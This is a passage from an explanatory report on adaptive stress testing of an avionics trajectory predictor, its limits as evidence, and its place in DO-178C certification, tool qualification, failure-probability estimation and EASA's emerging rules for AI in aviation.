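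Moss and colleagues use miss distances on the database routes as a proxy for those they would expect in the real world. None of the database routes had a miss distance within a factor of 60 of the 10-foot threshold. The failures they found are therefore much more relevant to unusual routes that a crew might build by hand than to the published routes that aircraft normally fly.

### Tests that would separate the causes

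Moss and colleagues left out their sensitivity analysis for brevity, so the effects of the exploration constant, the widening limits and the other settings are unknown. Without a run that omits the reuse of the best seed, it is also unclear whether the tree search or the reuse step produced most of the result.

The experiment also didn't compare AST with a simpler method, such as a program that samples plans at random until one fails, then keeps most of that plan and varies the rest. Because AST's failures seem to have been so alike, such a program might also have collected thousands of them. A comparison would show how much the tree contributes. Moss and colleagues did run checks of this kind in the runway study, where they compared their new search with other sampling methods on three seeds and tested how much each part of the search contributed.

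None of these experiments would show how a wrong arc affects a flight. Moss and colleagues say engineers would have to simulate each failure in the full system, with models of the aircraft's motion, guidance and control feedback, to judge its operational effect.

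## What part can such testing play in certifying airborne software?

Moss and colleagues propose adaptive stress testing (AST) for "confidence testing during development", in addition to requirements-based tests. They mention certification only to say that it rests on requirements-based testing under DO-178C. AST would be an alternative or an addition to the database runs that GE's engineers used during development, and the certification tests would not change.

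The US standards organisation RTCA publishes DO-178C, a document on developing and verifying airborne software. Requirements-based tests under DO-178C can miss the kind of failure that AST found, which is the main reason to use both kinds of testing.

### The evidence that regulators ask for

Regulators recognise DO-178C in two closely matched documents, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s *AMC 20-115D* (2017). The FAA lists its document as active. Both describe DO-178C as an acceptable means of compliance but not the only one. A manufacturer that prefers another method has to show EASA that the method ensures an equivalent level of software safety.

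To certify airborne software, engineers first list the functions of each aircraft system, judge how serious a failure of each one could be, and give the software a level from A to D, or E if its failure would not affect safety. The severities and probabilities below follow a chart from an industry guideline, reproduced in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023).

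| Software level | Severity of the failure | Probability limit per flight hour | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | As for B, and each condition must affect its decision independently |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | As for C, and each decision must go both ways |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | Each statement must run |
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | None |

The probabilities apply to failures of aircraft systems. Engineers do not normally assign a failure probability to conventional software, because deterministic software fails on the same inputs every time, unlike a worn part, which may break on any flight. DO-178C therefore controls software by requiring rigour in its development. It sets more objectives for higher software levels, and the FAA expects an applicant to meet all of those for the assigned level.

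Many of these objectives concern traceability. Durand and colleagues explain that developers have to link each requirement to the code that implements it, the tests that verify that code, and the test results. The links show that the code fulfils every requirement and contains nothing extra.

Developers write two kinds of test from the requirements. Normal-range tests use valid inputs, including values at the edges of the permitted range. Robustness tests use abnormal inputs, such as a waypoint with an impossible latitude, to check that the software responds acceptably.

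Structural coverage measures how much of the code those tests exercised. Suppose a line in the predictor applies a special formula if a leg is short and the turn is sharp. Statement coverage requires a test that reaches the formula. Decision coverage also requires a test that skips it. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the decision on its own. This takes at least three tests: one with a short leg and a sharp turn, one with only the short leg, and one with only the sharp turn.

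If the programmer never thought about very short legs, however, the code has no special formula for the tests to cover. The tests can then exercise every line and every decision without including two waypoints 486 feet apart, and coverage analysis won't reveal the missing formula because it only finds existing code that the tests didn't run.

A missing requirement causes a similar problem. Rushby's *Aircraft Software Certification* describes the predecessor standard, DO-178B, as about correctness rather than safety. The safety analysis ends at the system requirements, and nearly everything after that concerns whether the software implements them correctly. If no requirement covers nearly coincident waypoints, the developers may have no reason to test them. AST doesn't require anyone to think of the case in advance, but someone still has to define what counts as a failure.

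### Where AST could fit

In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Software*, Hochwarth, Lee and colleagues (2021) asked where AST belongs in the software life cycle, which aspects of it do not fit, and which objectives it satisfies. Four of the nine authors, including Moss, had worked on the trajectory predictor study.

Moss and colleagues argue for AST on the grounds that software can pass requirements-based tests of its units and components and still fail under realistic operating conditions. They also consider it important to test the integrated system, because components that behave safely alone can interact badly. The 2020 experiment tested only the predictor, so it did not provide evidence about the integrated system.

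Hochwarth and colleagues conclude that AST is useful for finding errors and appears to align with certification under both DO-178C and the Overarching Properties. This is not regulatory acceptance, and a manufacturer would still have to agree with the regulator on what an AST result counts towards. They based their work on benefits seen in a prototype and considered how AST might enter a production workflow, so AST was evidently not yet an established part of one.

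The Overarching Properties are an alternative to a long list of objectives. An applicant argues that the product has three properties:

- *Intent* means that the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour people want.
- *Correctness* means that the product implements the defined behaviour under foreseeable operating conditions.
- *Innocuity* means that any part of the product that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

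Under this approach, the failure with two close waypoints would be a defect of intent if nobody had decided how the predictor should handle them, or a defect of correctness if the code broke a requirement that covered them. AST seems best suited to finding counterexamples to correctness, because its model of flight plans and winds is meant to describe foreseeable conditions. A single counterexample can refute a claim of correctness, but a search that finds none gives the claim only limited support.

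### From a failure to a correction

If AST finds the failure with two waypoints 486 feet apart, an engineer would first replay the saved flight plan to reproduce the error. The engineer could then remove the other waypoints one at a time and vary the distance between the close pair. This would reduce the 12-waypoint route to a small test case and might show at what separation the error begins.

The next step is to find the requirement that the predictor broke. This may be difficult, because the 10-foot condition was part of the AST experiment and may not match any of GE's requirements. If a requirement sets a tolerance for arc lengths, the code is wrong and the existing tests missed the error. If another part of the flight management system (FMS) is supposed to reject such waypoints, the engineer has to check that it does.

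If no requirement applies, someone has to write one. The predictor could reject the second waypoint, merge the two, or fly a path that passes both within a stated tolerance. These choices affect the crew differently, so the decision should go back to the people responsible for system safety. EASA's guidance supports dealing with such cases early, as it lists division by zero among the foreseeable sources of software error and recommends that developers specify protection against such errors in the requirements. Duplicate waypoints could plausibly cause one, since the leg between them has zero length and no direction.

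After correcting the code, the engineer adds a test for the requirement and repeats any earlier tests that the change could affect. If a regulator had already approved the software, EASA would also expect a change impact analysis, in which the developer identifies what the change affects and what needs verifying again. GE's predictor was still in development, so correcting it then would have avoided much of this work.

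The engineer should also replay the other saved failures, which takes one predictor run each. If the correction removes nearly all of the 4,394 failures, they probably had a common cause. Any that remain may point to a second fault. A new search is also worthwhile, because most of its runs would no longer go to the old failures.

The new test can count as certification evidence because it traces to a requirement, even though a random search led to it. Moss and colleagues reported the failures they found to GE's engineers, but do not say whether GE changed the predictor as a result.

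### Qualifying the tool

A company that relies on a software tool during certification may have to qualify it, which means showing that it is dependable enough for its purpose. DO-178C requires this when a tool eliminates, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies the tool's output. A companion document, DO-330, describes the work required for each of five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5.

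TQL-1 applies to a tool that could introduce an error into Level A software, such as a code generator. AST produces no airborne code, but it could fail to detect an error. Verification tools of this kind normally need TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the software is Level A or B and the company uses the tool's results to justify omitting other verification or development work.

Moss and colleagues did not use AST to replace any certification tests, so it should not have needed qualification. An engineer can check each failure it finds by replaying it. AST would need qualification if a manufacturer wanted to omit some robustness tests because it had found no failures. Nobody can replay a failure that the search missed, so the manufacturer would have to show that the search is reliable. That would be difficult with the published evidence, which comes from one run with one set of search settings.

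A narrower use would be easier to justify. A manufacturer could use AST to generate flight plans, choose a few hundred of them, trace each one to a requirement, and have engineers review the results. The learner would then only supply inputs. If the manufacturer also automated the review, the program that compares arc lengths would probably need qualification, because an error in it could let a faulty path pass.

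### When the search finds nothing

A search of 5,000 flight plans that finds no failure leaves almost all possible plans untested. If the plans were drawn independently at random, a tester could still calculate an upper limit on the failure rate under the assumed distribution. That calculation does not apply to AST, because it chooses later plans based on earlier results. The search might also have missed failures because it concentrated on harmless plans, or because the discrepancy did not increase gradually enough to guide it.

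The result would also apply only to the failure that the tester defined. A predictor that turned an aircraft the wrong way, like the Rockwell Collins systems that the FAA ordered operators to correct, could still give an arc length consistent with its own angle and radius, and so pass this test on every route.

Larger random samples can provide only limited assurance. Under the usual statistical assumptions, a tester needs about 30,000 independent runs without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, and about 3 billion to be as confident that it is below one in a billion. EASA cautions that relying on probabilistic approaches or static analyses alone may not be appropriate for software at Levels A and B, and recommends considering protection that works while the software is running. The FAA and EASA recognise DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C on formal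 methods, for properties that need proof.

### Estimating a probability of failure

Moss and colleagues developed Bayesian safety validation, the method in their 2023 runway study, both to find a system's failures and to estimate how often it fails. The method builds a surrogate model, a fast statistical approximation of the system under test. For any input, the surrogate predicts whether the system would fail and how uncertain that prediction is. For the surrogate, the researchers used a Gaussian process, which predicts the result for a new input from the results at nearby ones.

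In each round, the method chooses three inputs for the real system. The first is a likely input where the surrogate is very uncertain. The second lies near the predicted boundary between success and failure, and the third is a random draw from the likely inputs in the predicted failure region. It then runs the system on all three, adds the results to its data and refits the surrogate.

At the end, for a deterministic system, it checks the surrogate's predictions over a fine grid of inputs and weights each one by its likelihood in operation:

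$$\hat{p}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{\sum_i p(x_i)\,\hat{g}(x_i)}{\sum_i p(x_i)}$$

Here $p(x_i)$ is the likelihood of input $x_i$ in operation, and $\hat{g}(x_i)$ is 1 if the surrogate predicts a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are only four possible inputs, with likelihoods of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, and the surrogate predicts failure for only the last. The estimated probability of failure is then 2 per cent, even though one input in four is predicted to fail.

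A good search for failures can give a poor estimate of their probability, as an experiment on a simple artificial problem shows. The problem had two separate failure regions and a known failure probability. With 90 runs, sampling only from the predicted failure region produced failures in 71 per cent of runs, but the estimated probability was off by 22 per cent. Using all three ways of choosing inputs produced failures in only 30 per cent of runs but cut the error to 3.6 per cent, because the runs in safe regions showed where the system did not fail. AST's 88 per cent in the trajectory predictor test was a good result for a search, but it gave little information about where the predictor did not fail.

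The main test used a neural network that finds runways in camera images. Moss and colleagues generated the images in a flight simulator, varying the approach angle and the distance to the runway. They assumed that approach angles cluster around 3 degrees and that the system needs to detect the runway more often as the aircraft gets closer. They counted it as a failure when the network missed the runway.

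The method found failures in 571 of 999 runs, or 57 per cent, and estimated the failure probability at 0.58 per cent. The estimate settled after just over 400 runs. Random sampling would be expected to find only about six failures in the same number of runs, too few for a precise estimate. The network's true failure probability is unknown, so this test could not measure the estimate's error. Moss and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on the assumed operating conditions. They suggest learning those conditions from flight data and checking a selection of simulated cases in real flights.

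The same procedure would be hard to apply to GE's trajectory predictor. A runway image depended on two inputs, which the researchers could cover with a grid of 500 by 500 points. A 12-waypoint plan has 48 inputs, and testing even two values for each would give about 280 trillion combinations. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that a grid may not scale to many inputs and suggest adaptive sampling instead. The surrogate could also miss a failure that occurs only when two waypoints are very close together, because that region is a narrow part of the input space.

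### Software that learns, and tests that learn

A failure probability has a clearer place in certifying the runway detector than in certifying GE's predictor. The detector learned its millions of parameters from images, and Durand and colleagues explain that developers cannot trace these parameters to requirements in the way DO-178C expects. They propose tracking the training data and model versions, testing the finished network as a black box, and comparing its estimated failure probability with a requirement. The conventional software around the network would still follow DO-178C.

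In their example, a missed runway is a major failure, so the detector has Level C and a limit of one failure in 10,000 approaches. The estimated failure rate of 0.58 per cent is 58 times that limit, and they use it to illustrate a system that does not meet its requirement. The developer could activate the detector only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where it meets the limit. The developer could also improve the network, but Durand and colleagues would disclose only the general characteristics of the failures, not the individual failing cases. Otherwise, the developer could train the network to pass those cases without making it more reliable elsewhere. The researchers were using this work to supplement the FAA certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

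EASA is writing rules for learned components of this kind. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) lists the evidence it wants about an AI system, including how developers selected the training data, how robust the model is, and how operators will monitor it in service. In November 2025 the agency responded to the EU's AI Act by publishing NPA 2025-07, a proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA was still moving towards such requirements in September 2026.

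EASA also released a draft of its third AI concept paper in June 2026 for a ten-week consultation. EASA says the draft extends its technical guidance to reinforcement learning, which AST uses. GE's trajectory predictor contains no trained model, so guidance on learned components would not apply to it, even if it had been tested with reinforcement learning.

The tester is different, because EASA's 2026 paper also covers AI-based tools that approved organisations use. The agency's position is close to the existing approach to tool qualification. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If an organisation relies on unverified output in safety-related work, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. AST might not need qualification when it produces a failing flight plan, since an engineer can replay the plan and measure the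 arc. It should be qualified if a manufacturer relies on its report that it found no failures without such a check.
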